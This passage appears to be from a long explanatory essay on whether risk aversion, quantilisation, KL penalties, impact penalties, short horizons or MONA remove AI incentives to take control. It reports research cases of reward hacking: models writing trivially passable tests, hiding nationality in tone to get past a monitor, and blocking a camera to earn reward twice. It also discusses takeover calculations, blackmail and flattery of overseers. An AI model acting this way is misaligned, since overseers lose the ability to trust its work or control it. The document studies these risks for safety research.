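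Suppose the AI could achieve that reduction by secretly influencing a few suppliers, but would lose its salary if people caught it. If the salary was otherwise certain, the AI would gain by interfering if the chance of getting caught was below about 1.8 per cent. Doubling the salary to about 800 paperclips would lower that limit to about 0.03 per cent. Generous pay therefore helps here too, but the AI can still have a reason to take control when it can do so quietly and at little risk.

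An AI might also rebel to prevent a disaster. In another of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, there is a 20 per cent chance of 2,000 red paperclips, which a successful takeover would prevent. Rebellion has an even chance of success, so it reduces the risk to 10 per cent. Cooperation leaves the risk at 20 per cent, but the AI still cooperates because it expects to be paid 394 blue paperclips in 51 per cent of the bad cases, and each payment would offset about 98 per cent of the lost utility. The remaining expected loss is equivalent to a 9.998 per cent chance of the full disaster, slightly less than the 10 per cent chance under rebellion.

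This result holds only if the AI can spend its salary after the disaster has started. If the disaster also made money worthless or destroyed the AI, the salary wouldn't help, and the AI would again have a reason to seek control.

### Would a risk-averse AI still be useful?

Critics have objected that an AI has to take risks to help run a large company or solve hard research problems. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would be averse only to risks with its own resources. Hedge funds employ traders who are cautious with their own money, and design bonuses to encourage those traders to be bolder with the fund's money. A company could similarly pay its AI so that each extra dollar the AI earned for the company raised the AI's utility by the same amount.

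Payment might get better work out of a misaligned AI. Suppose such an AI could answer a safety question, but doing so would reduce its chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 per cent. A risk-neutral AI would demand almost 2 per cent of the universe, while an AI with α = 0.01 would accept $1.99. This sum would pay only for help with the question, and the AI might still rebel afterwards.

Research that people can't yet evaluate is harder to buy. One critic imagined an AI advising people on how to control a more powerful successor. If people pay only for advice they like, an AI that cares a lot about a small immediate payment may flatter them. Thornley replies that people could pay a basic wage whether or not they accept the advice, and add a bonus once they can judge it. If that takes five years and the AI discounts at 10 per cent a year, the bonus has to be about $633 to match a payment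 of $394 today. This gives the AI a reason to provide advice that keeps people alive and able to judge its work, if it expects them to keep their promise for that long.

Another critic argued that risk-neutral AIs might be safer in one respect, since they would attempt hopeless takeovers early and people would catch them. Cautious AIs might wait until they were stronger. Thornley replied that an AI would attempt an early takeover only if it had some real chance, and that people can get evidence of misalignment more safely. They could give an AI $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity and see whether it buys something else. The same critic replied that developers may not want to use an AI that has shown it is misaligned. If they keep retraining until no AI accepts a deal, they might end up with AIs that hide their aims better.

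Thornley and MacAskill present risk aversion as a backup. Developers would still try to give AIs good goals, and the payments would matter if that failed.

### Can developers train it?

A trainer can calculate exactly which of two gambles the target AI should choose, but it can be hard to tell whether millions of lines of code follow an instruction. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest paying AIs during ordinary reinforcement learning, so that each point of reward adds the same amount to their utility. A policy that maximises expected reward then also maximises the target utility function. If each point is worth 0.1 units of utility and α = 0.01, the first point earns the AI $10.54 and the second $11.78, because a richer AI needs more money for the same gain in utility.

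However, an AI that cared only about reward and ignored the money would do equally well in training. So the payments would discourage an AI from being risk-neutral about money, but wouldn't ensure that it cared about money at all. The AI also wouldn't learn anything about risk from this method in tasks where the total reward can take only two values.

The larger worry is that training can safely use only small gambles, while the choice that matters is whether to try to take over the world. To test whether risk aversion carries over to larger stakes, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The table shows how often the model chose the safer option, which they call "Cooperate",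 at astronomical stakes.

| Training method | Safer option chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked examples of correct answers | about 70% |
| Worked examples, some with equally good options | about 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The effects also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. The effects are large for such cheap training, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that they aren't consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. An AI that chose correctly 70 per cent of the time would have a less than 3 per cent chance of resisting all of ten independent opportunities to rebel.

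The questions are also easier than the real choice. In one medium-stakes question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. It loses everything if the gamble fails. With α = 0.01, the correct answer is in practice the option with the smaller chance of ruin. A model could answer many such questions correctly by always picking the option less likely to ruin it, without having a stable attitude to resources that would affect how it acted.

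Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train a more general disposition. They wrote twelve versions of a short document in which the model describes itself as risk-averse in resources but not timid. They gave one copy of the model this document in its instructions and trained a second copy, without the document, to respond as the first would to 960 open-ended situations, such as planning a budget or handling an emergency. The training included no menus of gambles with numerical probabilities, which was the format of the main test. They did this with Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B.

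On the main test, both Gemma models did almost as well as copies that were given the document, while the Qwen models improved much less. But when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by making the model use a software tool or divide up a budget, the best-trained version of each Qwen model made the right choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on gambles. On Gemma, training on gambles worked at least as well. The trained Gemma-4-31B was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion, and an AI with that fault might prefer small, safe thefts to its salary.

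Training also changed some other attitudes, including strengthening all four models' preference for immediate rewards, which could make deferred bonuses less effective. If an AI discounted the future at 50 per cent a year instead of 10, the bonus payable after five years would have to rise from $633 to about $3,000 to be worth as much to it.

Scores for power-seeking changed only modestly, and scores for wealth-seeking stayed close to where they started. Scores for wanting to survive rose in some models and fell in others. These scores come from written questions, so they measure how the models describe their preferences. They provide no evidence that the training reduced power-seeking, and little evidence that it made it much worse. Dhoot and colleagues warn that an increase in a model's power-seeking could cancel out the benefit of easier deals.

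Ordinary development may be shifting models' attitudes to risk in different directions. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, found that newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral. Offered an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on the study's scale. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other leading models, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so risk-averse that it often refused to choose.

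Risk neutrality over a few tokens doesn't rule out strong risk aversion over a universe. If a token were worth a dollar, an AI with α = 0.01 would also value that gamble at about 9.5 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent. Most of their gambles also had even odds, and a small chance of enormous power could lead to quite different choices.

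## Does staying close to ordinary behaviour limit the incentive?

A designer can also keep the AI's objective unchanged and limit how far its behaviour departs from what people ordinarily do. Few factory managers try to take over the world, so an AI that chose plans much as they do would rarely try to. It is hard to let the AI do better than the managers without losing this protection.

### Picking at random from the best ordinary plans

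Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantiliser in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's summary of her work, describes how it chooses:

1. It starts from a distribution that gives the chance of a person choosing each possible plan.
2. It ranks the plans by expected score.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked plans whose chances add up to a fraction q, and discards the rest.
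4. It picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their original chances.

If q is 1 per cent, the chances of the remaining plans add up to 1/100, so the quantiliser multiplies each of them by 100 to make the total 1. A discarded plan has no chance at all. For every plan, therefore:

chance under the quantiliser ≤ ordinary chance / q

Now suppose each plan does some amount of harm, which can be zero but not negative. The expected harm is the sum of each plan's chance multiplied by its harm. Since no chance grows by more than a factor of 1/q, neither does the sum:

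expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

If a manager would choose a power-seeking plan one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 1 per cent would choose such a plan at most once in ten thousand times. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which plans are harmful. It is also the same whether the AI has to maximise widgets, make exactly 15 or keep the variance small, because the objective affects only how the plans are ranked.

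The incentive remains, since a takeover that scores best still ranks first, but a quantiliser seldom acts on it. As q shrinks, the agent behaves more like a maximiser. If q is one in a million and power-seeking plans fill the top millionth of the ranking, the quantiliser always picks one of them.

Taylor proved that no rule with the same limit on harm can guarantee a higher expected score than a quantiliser. To keep every possible kind of harm within that limit, a rule can't multiply any plan's usual chance of being chosen by more than 1/q. The expected score is highest when the rule raises the top plans' chances by that factor and drops the other plans, as a quantiliser does. When plans tie at the cut-off, the version Turner and Tadepalli use divides the remaining chance among them according to how common each plan is, so it favours ordinary ways of filling an order for 15 widgets.

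MIRI points out that a quantiliser, unlike a satisficer, will rarely hand its job to a maximiser if people rarely would. However, engineers often build software that maximises something, so the chance of a person doing this may not be very small.

With a moderate q, something close to a quantiliser is easy to build. An AI can draw 100 plans from the ordinary distribution and carry out the best one. The chance that any of the 100 seeks power is again at most 100 times the ordinary chance. For a q of one in a billion, drawing enough plans would take a huge amount of computation, so the AI would need some other way to find good ones. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one of the risk-aversion proposal's authors called training a quantiliser an open problem.

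### Safe among the plans that achieve something

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The chosen apple is probably fine, even though nobody has checked each one. The paper also raises the question of where a trustworthy distribution would come from.

Turner warns that safety on average isn't enough if most of the plans in the distribution are useless, because people will keep running the AI until it does something interesting. So power-seeking must also be rare among the interesting plans.

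Suppose one ordinary plan in 100,000 would solve a hard research problem or achieve something else remarkable, and a tenth of those plans do it by seeking power. The overall rate of power-seeking is then one in a million, as before. With q = 1 per cent, a single run has at most a one in 10,000 chance of seeking power and at most a one in 1,000 chance of achieving anything remarkable. If people run the AI until it succeeds, the chance that the successful plan seeks power is 10 per cent. The quantiliser's guarantee still holds for each run, but success takes about a thousand runs.

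### Hidden benefits and repeated choices

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee is useful. It splits the designer's true score into a part the agent can see and a hidden part that only the demonstrations reflect. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the demonstrators' score by k points on average, it lowers a quantiliser's average score by at most k/q points. No rule that mixes imitation with optimising can guarantee a smaller limit on this loss.

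The result depends on the hidden part having an upper limit. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 points and the other half do 1,000 points of hidden harm, so ordinary behaviour breaks even on average. A quantiliser might keep only harmful plans. The limit on harm still applies, but ordinary behaviour does an average of 500 points of harm before counting the benefits, so a limit of 100 times that gives no protection. Carey found that in such cases only pure imitation has a guarantee.

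He also tested quantilisers on three games with faulty scores. In the first, the agent had to drive a car out of a valley to a finishing line, but its score rewarded being far to the right, so an optimising agent stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and the optimiser fell over. In the third, a pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. Quantilisers did better than the optimisers in all three games. They did clearly better than imitating the human players only with the hopping robot, at q = 1 per cent, and somewhat worse in the other two games. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball.

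Repeated choices can also weaken this limit. Suppose a takeover requires ten particular messages, one a day, and a manager has an independent 1 per cent chance of sending each. The chance that the manager sends all ten is one in 10²⁰. An AI that applies q = 1 per cent to each day's choice separately could be certain to send all ten. If it applies the rule once to the whole ten-day plan, the chance is at most one in 10¹⁸.

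Choosing whole plans is safer than choosing each day's action separately, but it achieves less. Suppose a manager's daily choices give expected outputs that are normally distributed around 15 widgets a day, with a standard deviation of 3. An AI that picks from the top 1 per cent of choices each day averages about 23 widgets a day. If it picks from the top 1 per cent of ten-day plans, it averages only about 17.5, because good and bad days mostly cancel out in ordinary plans. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives losses like this as the reason for not expecting limits on the amount of optimisation to be a cost-effective safety measure.

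### Penalising divergence from a reference

Developers of language models commonly use a softer restriction. They train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then train the language model to earn high rewards from it. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a language model that maximised this reward alone might exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, often the same language model after it has learned to imitate good examples:

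training score = expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that appeared in Marklund and colleagues' theorem. Here it is the average, over what the trained model actually does, of:

ln(chance under the trained model / chance under the reference)

The natural logarithm gives an answer in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

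A quantiliser limits the factor by which any plan's probability can rise, while a KL penalty applies only to the average. The difference is large for rare events. A quantiliser with q = 1 per cent has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from ordinary behaviour. An AI limited only by that total divergence could raise the chance of a takeover from one in a million to about 38 per cent and otherwise behave normally. The quantiliser could raise it to at most 0.01 per cent.

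With a penalty in place of a fixed allowance, the best policy has a simple form, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper about image-generating models, uses to analyse how they exploit faulty rewards:

chance under the best policy ∝ chance under the reference × e^(reward/β)

The objective now matters a great deal. Suppose a takeover is certain to succeed, and the reference policy attempts one with a probability of one in a million and otherwise does ordinary work. For the AI with a target of exactly 15 widgets, ordinary work scores −9 and a takeover scores −0.01. With β = 1, the chance of a takeover rises by a factor of about 8,000, to 0.8 per cent. With β = 0.5, it rises to more than 98 per cent.

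For a widget maximiser that could make a billion widgets, a takeover is practically certain with either value of β. To keep the chance of a takeover at 0.8 per cent, β would have to be about 110 million. But with such a strong penalty, ten extra widgets would change the chance that the AI chooses a plan by less than one part in ten million, so the AI would hardly improve on the reference. A KL penalty protects people much better when the reward has a ceiling.

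### When the reference is an imitation

The reference policy is usually a model of how people behave, and the model can be wrong. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such errors can undermine the penalty even if the people being modelled would never do anything dangerous.

Suppose an operator would never cut the power to a hospital. A careful imitator that has never seen the operator in that position will still assign the action a small probability. If the AI takes the action with that same probability, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the operator is infinite. Training an imitator ensures that it allows for whatever people do, but does not ensure that it rules out what they would never do.

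An AI can exploit this by waiting for something new to happen. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that uses every computable explanation of people's behaviour, giving more weight to shorter programs. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, then predicts that the person will maximise the AI's reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so if the extra instruction takes 50 bits to write, the second explanation has at least 1/2⁵⁰ of the first one's weight. When the event occurs, the AI can switch to maximising its reward, and its total divergence from the imitator will be about 50 bits, however long it continues.

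More training data hardly helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, so the AI needs a longer instruction to describe one, but that length grows extremely slowly. The theorem shows that a dangerous policy can stay within a modest limit on departures from ordinary behaviour, but not that ordinary training would find one. It also assumes an ideal imitator, which no real system is.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a student's replies. Mixtral without this training played the student and also served as the reference. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the teacher could diverge from the reference by 20 nats over a whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, and so did the student in response. Most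 of the divergence came at the start, because the reference model gives continued silence a high probability once it has begun. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was only partly silent.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to an event with a chance of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data had such a silent teacher, so the agent had probably exploited the imitator's uncertainty. Lengthening the conversations without raising the allowance did not make silence less frequent, and with a 20-nat allowance it made silence more frequent. A limit on divergence per word can therefore be misleading. However, a silent teacher isn't dangerous, and the experiment didn't test the theoretical argument's assumption that highly rewarded policies are usually simple.

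Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the operator's behaviour and gives each action its lowest probability under any of them. If the probability of cutting the power is 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and zero under three explanations, the imitator uses zero, and an AI with any finite allowance for departing from the imitator can never do it. The imitator's probabilities now add up to less than 1, and the AI asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true explanation is in the set, staying close to this imitator keeps the AI at least as close to the real operator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues accept that the approach could limit what a very capable system achieves.

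### Rare and enormous rewards

A KL penalty can also fail when the reference is perfect but the reward is wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the true value of an outcome plus an error. The penalty's effectiveness depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare.

Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance of exceeding t. The chance of an error above a million is then one in 10¹². An AI that raises this chance to one in 10,000 gains at least 100 points of reward on average, while its divergence from ordinary behaviour is less than 0.002 nats. If errors were light-tailed, with an e^(−t) chance of exceeding t, raising the chance to one in 10,000 would produce a divergence of about 100 nats.

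Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the reference policy and being no more useful than it. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty on divergence makes the best policy more and more useful.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language and found that their rewards looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would earn extreme rewards. Using the best example 1 per cent of the time would have increased the divergence from the reference by more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those models, but a reward that counts widgets or dollars is different. If a takeover yields a billion widgets and has a one in a million chance under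 the reference, raising that chance to one in 10,000 adds about 99,000 widgets on average and increases the divergence by less than 0.0004 nats. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, and that other policies also score highly, so training needn't lead to these bad ones.

Later experiments give some reason to doubt that the KL penalty does much against faulty rewards in practice. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training a model to please a weaker AI judge with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar exploitation of the weaker one at every weight, as it did with no penalty. Researchers have therefore tried other ways of restraining training:

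- *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises unusual responses as the reward model represents them, which leaves the language model freer in its choice of words.
- *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model matter little, because the reward tends to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in a range of tests. Periodically updating the reference policy also helped.
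- Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the directions in which training can change the model. In mathematical tasks this delayed the use of shortcuts.

All of these experiments concern exploiting a reward, and none gave the model an opportunity to gain power.

### Penalising changes in ability

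An AI could stay close to ordinary behaviour in another sense, by having little effect on the world. The best-known method that targets power is attainable utility preservation, which Turner developed with colleagues from 2018. It gives the AI a main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. At each step:

score = task reward − λ × average of |ability after acting − ability after doing nothing|

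Ability here means how well the AI could do on an auxiliary goal if it tried, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count.

The average ability in this formula is close to Turner and colleagues' measure of power, so the penalty targets power almost directly. If an action raises the AI's ability on every auxiliary goal, the average change is the AI's gain in power over those goals. If some abilities rise and others fall, the penalty is larger than the net change. The designer doesn't have to list factories, money or off switches, because the penalty applies to anything that makes the AI generally more capable.

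Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), brings together the early tests. In small grid worlds, an agent with the penalty took a longer path instead of pushing a box irreversibly into a corner. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described another test, in which the agent would be switched off unless it intervened. At many penalty strengths it let itself be switched off, because intervening would have left it more capable than doing nothing. Later tests used SafeLife, a more complex game with patterns that grow and change by themselves. One auxiliary goal was enough there, and the agent sometimes did better at its main task than an agent without the penalty.

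These are good results, but they come from grid worlds, where the available rewards are far smaller than a billion widgets. To see how the penalty works with a larger reward, suppose the AI's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal is measured from 0 to 1. Suppose also that, compared with doing nothing, ordinary work changes this ability by 0.01 on average, and a takeover that is certain to succeed changes it by 0.6.

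| | Exactly 15 widgets, λ = 20 | As many as possible, λ = 20 | As many as possible, λ = 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −225 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary work | −9.2 | 14.8 | about −20 million |
| Takeover | −12.01 | about 1 billion | about −200 million |

The AI with the exact target does its ordinary work. The maximiser takes over if the penalty is weak and does nothing if it is strong, and no value of λ makes ordinary work its best choice. The penalty can't exceed λ, while the reward for a takeover is enormous. An auxiliary goal without a ceiling, such as making as many teacups as possible, would help. A takeover might increase the number of teacups the AI could make by a billion, while ordinary work might increase it by one. With λ = 2, ordinary work would then score 13 and a takeover about minus a billion.

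Choosing the auxiliary goals therefore requires some judgement about which changes matter. In the AXRP interview, Turner suggested describing these goals in the same terms as the main task, because goals about the position of every molecule in a room would penalise changes that nobody cares about. He also discussed penalising only large increases in the AI's ability to achieve its main goal, so that it could make widgets but couldn't become vastly better at making them.

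The penalty measures the AI's power, while people care about their own power. These are closely related if people act mainly through the AI and can still correct it. But an AI could reduce people's power without increasing its own, for example by helping one company dominate the others. Turner also didn't think the method would prevent an AI from manipulating people, except where manipulation would help the AI gain power.

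### Little impact compared with what?

Minimising impact also pushes a variable to an extreme, so a penalty on impact might itself reward an AI for gaining control. Whether it does depends mostly on the baseline, which is the situation the AI compares its effects with.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was when the AI started | The AI tries to stop all change, including change that other people cause |
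| The world as it would be if the AI had never acted | The AI undoes the benefits of its own work |
| The world as it would be if the AI did nothing from now on | The AI doesn't prevent harm that it has already set in motion |

The first baseline works like a homeostatic objective, with today's value of every variable as its set point. Such an objective can reward control far more than an order for 15 widgets does. In the earlier example, with a squared penalty on a single variable, the AI needed a 96 per cent chance of success to attempt a takeover. If the penalty instead covers 1,000 variables, each with a standard deviation of 3, the required chance falls to about 2.3 per cent, assuming that control would steady them all and a failed attempt would still ruin only the widget count.

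The second baseline leads to offsetting. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner for AXRP, gave the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed, so that the world stays the same.

Turner's early work used the third baseline. With that baseline, doing nothing carries no penalty, so even complete control couldn't reduce the penalty further. The AI also has no reason to undo its past successes or to stop other people from changing things. One of the grid worlds tested this with sushi moving along a conveyor belt until it fell off the end. The agent had no task, so any attempt to save the sushi would have shown that the penalty itself encouraged interference.

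Filan illustrates the drawback with an example from a paper by Victoria Krakovna. An AI opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase unless the AI closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the AI does nothing, so the AI would incur a penalty for saving it. The designer could have the AI compare what would happen over the next ten minutes, so that the broken vase counts against opening the door. But then the AI would incur a penalty for opening the door even if it planned to close it, and another for closing it.

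Filan suggested telling the AI to offset the effects of the wind but not those of people's choices, or to offset the side effects of its methods but not the effects of achieving its goal. Turner expected both rules to become messy and to leave loopholes in unusual cases. Doing nothing also isn't always harmless or even possible. For example, a car that stops steering on a motorway will have a large impact.

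By the time of the interview, Turner had become less hopeful about using impact penalties on very powerful systems. Even if the penalty worked, he expected competing firms to keep weakening it to get more out of their AIs, until one of them weakened it too much.

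## Does a short horizon, or a reward blind to some effects, remove the incentive?

An impact penalty lowers an AI's reward when it gains power. A designer can also try to make power useless to the AI. Power usually takes time to produce rewards, so an AI that counts only the next few rewards may have no incentive to gain it. The designer could also leave certain effects out of the reward, such as anything the AI gains by influencing people.

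### Time to use power

Suppose ordinary work earns an AI 1 point per step. Taking control uses up 10 steps, during which the AI earns nothing, and then triples its reward to 3 points per step. In a task of N steps, ordinary work earns N points and control earns 3(N − 10), so control pays if:

3(N − 10) > N

N > 15

If the task never ends, the designer can make later rewards count for less. The AI then multiplies a reward n steps away by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Ordinary work is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total and control is worth 3γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), so control pays if:

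3γ¹⁰ > 1

γ > 0.90 (approximately)

The risk of failure raises both thresholds. If half of all attempts to gain control fail and leave the AI with nothing, an attempt is worthwhile only in tasks of more than 30 steps, or with a discount factor above about 0.96.

The calculation is the same if the AI spends the 10 steps installing better machines that triple its output. An AI that is too impatient to spend 10 steps taking over a factory is therefore also too impatient to spend 10 steps improving one, which is the main drawback of a short horizon.

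Discounting protects people much less when control would increase the AI's reward enormously. If control multiplied the reward by a billion, the AI would get more discounted reward by seeking control at any discount factor above about 0.13. A deadline is more reliable, because in a task of 10 steps or fewer the AI never gets to use its control, however large the increase would be.

A deadline doesn't remove the incentive if the AI can gain control quickly. If gaining control took one step instead of 10, it would be worthwhile in any task of two steps or more. A capable program might do in an hour what would take a company months, so a deadline that seems short to people may give the AI plenty of time. The AI may also need very little control. If its score is the number on a widget counter at the end of the day, it only has to take over the counter.

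Impatience can even make an AI more aggressive. Suppose it can earn 3 points now by diverting electricity from a hospital, after which people will switch it off for good. Ordinary work is worth 1/(1 − γ) points, so only an impatient AI, with γ below 2/3, gains by diverting the electricity. In many of the earlier examples, the AI was cautious because people might close the factory after a failed takeover, but this doesn't deter an AI that ignores everything after today. Designers may also shorten an AI's horizon by accident. For example, Dhoot and colleagues' risk-aversion training strengthened models' preference for immediate rewards.

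### A sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent that maximises only its reward for the current episode, a session with a strict deadline. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and the agent gets zero for any remaining steps.

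The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode is over. By then the agent has received every reward it cares about, so outside power can't help it. Tying the deadline to the door opening is safer than using a time limit alone, because the agent can't use anything outside the room before its rewards stop, however fast it thinks.

This argument describes the agent's real situation, but the agent acts on its beliefs. It might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that tricking the operator today could lead someone to change that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does.

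Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour explanations of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. An explanation that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, ten extra units divide the weight by 10 billion. An explanation in which outside events affect the current rewards must track those events during the episode, so it should need more memory than one that leaves them out.

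They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually stops using such explanations for good approaches 1. Besides assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer, the proof needs two conditions:

- The true explanation of the world is among those the agent considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate explanation that gives the agent a reason to influence the outside world needs more memory than the true one.

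Nobody can build an agent that meets the first condition, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. The second condition is unproven. Cohen and colleagues cite a public leaderboard where the better agents used more memory in larger environments, but this is weak evidence because it doesn't show that believing in a way to tamper with rewards takes extra memory.

The theorem also doesn't cover how the agent behaves before it settles on a safe explanation. At first a human mentor chooses the actions in many episodes, and the agent consults the mentor less as it learns. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. This seems plausible, but their argument for it is informal.

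Inside the room, the agent still has a reason to influence the operator. If it is rewarded for solving a problem, a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one. Cohen and colleagues think people could manage this problem by trial and error. For example, after discovering that one proposal was faulty, the operator could start a new episode and ask the agent for the best argument against the next proposal.

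They worry more about blackmail. The agent might threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing outside the room. But then the operator couldn't use the agent's work either. If the agent designs a cancer treatment, for example, someone has to take the design out of the room and test it.

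The agent can't run a factory, since that would require acting on the outside world. It could write a ten-year research plan, but the operator would have to reward the plan before anyone knew whether it worked.

### Approval instead of results

Rewarding plans before anyone sees the results can also be a deliberate safety measure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an AI to choose each action by a score with two parts:

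score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), the approval is the overseer's forecast of how much an action will help later. The AI gets no credit for what actually happens later, so any long-term planning it learns has to seem sensible to the overseer.

In the 10-step example, the AI loses 1 point of immediate reward by taking the first step towards control. Under MONA, the tripled reward that comes later doesn't count, so the AI takes that step only if the step earns over 1 point more approval than ordinary work. Installing better machines also loses the AI 1 point, but an overseer who understands the machines can approve of it. Unlike a discount factor, MONA can therefore distinguish a useful investment from a takeover.

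Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where an early action could corrupt a later reward. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and ten times as much for a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that almost any program could pass. It got a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the program influence how the model wrote its tests.

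In the second setting, the same model had to rewrite a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model hinted at nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality. With MONA, its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without that information.

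The experiment shows that training can produce a hidden code, but not that the monitor caused it. The model may have learned the hints to avoid the monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality, but it also used hints in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded those mentions.

The third setting is the closest to a seizure of control. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The task ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and earn the point twice. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, while the MONA agent delivered one box as intended. The approval came from a policy that already behaved properly, so this result mostly confirms that the method works when the overseer's forecasts are good. When errors were added to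 the forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

A fourth setting, in which two agents bid in auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but it didn't, so they couldn't test whether MONA prevents collusion.

MONA no longer removes the original incentive if the overseer waits to see how a plan turns out before approving its first step. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the result as the approval. The model soon learned to hint at nationality again, because the copy responded to the hints.

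Farquhar and colleagues prove that the AI has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the current reward and the overseer's approval. It can gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, or by any trick that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Each step therefore has to be too small for the AI to do serious damage, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that this could severely restrict a very capable AI. An overseer might also approve of the AI gaining control. For example, a factory owner who likes expansion might approve each purchase of a rival until the AI ran the whole industry.

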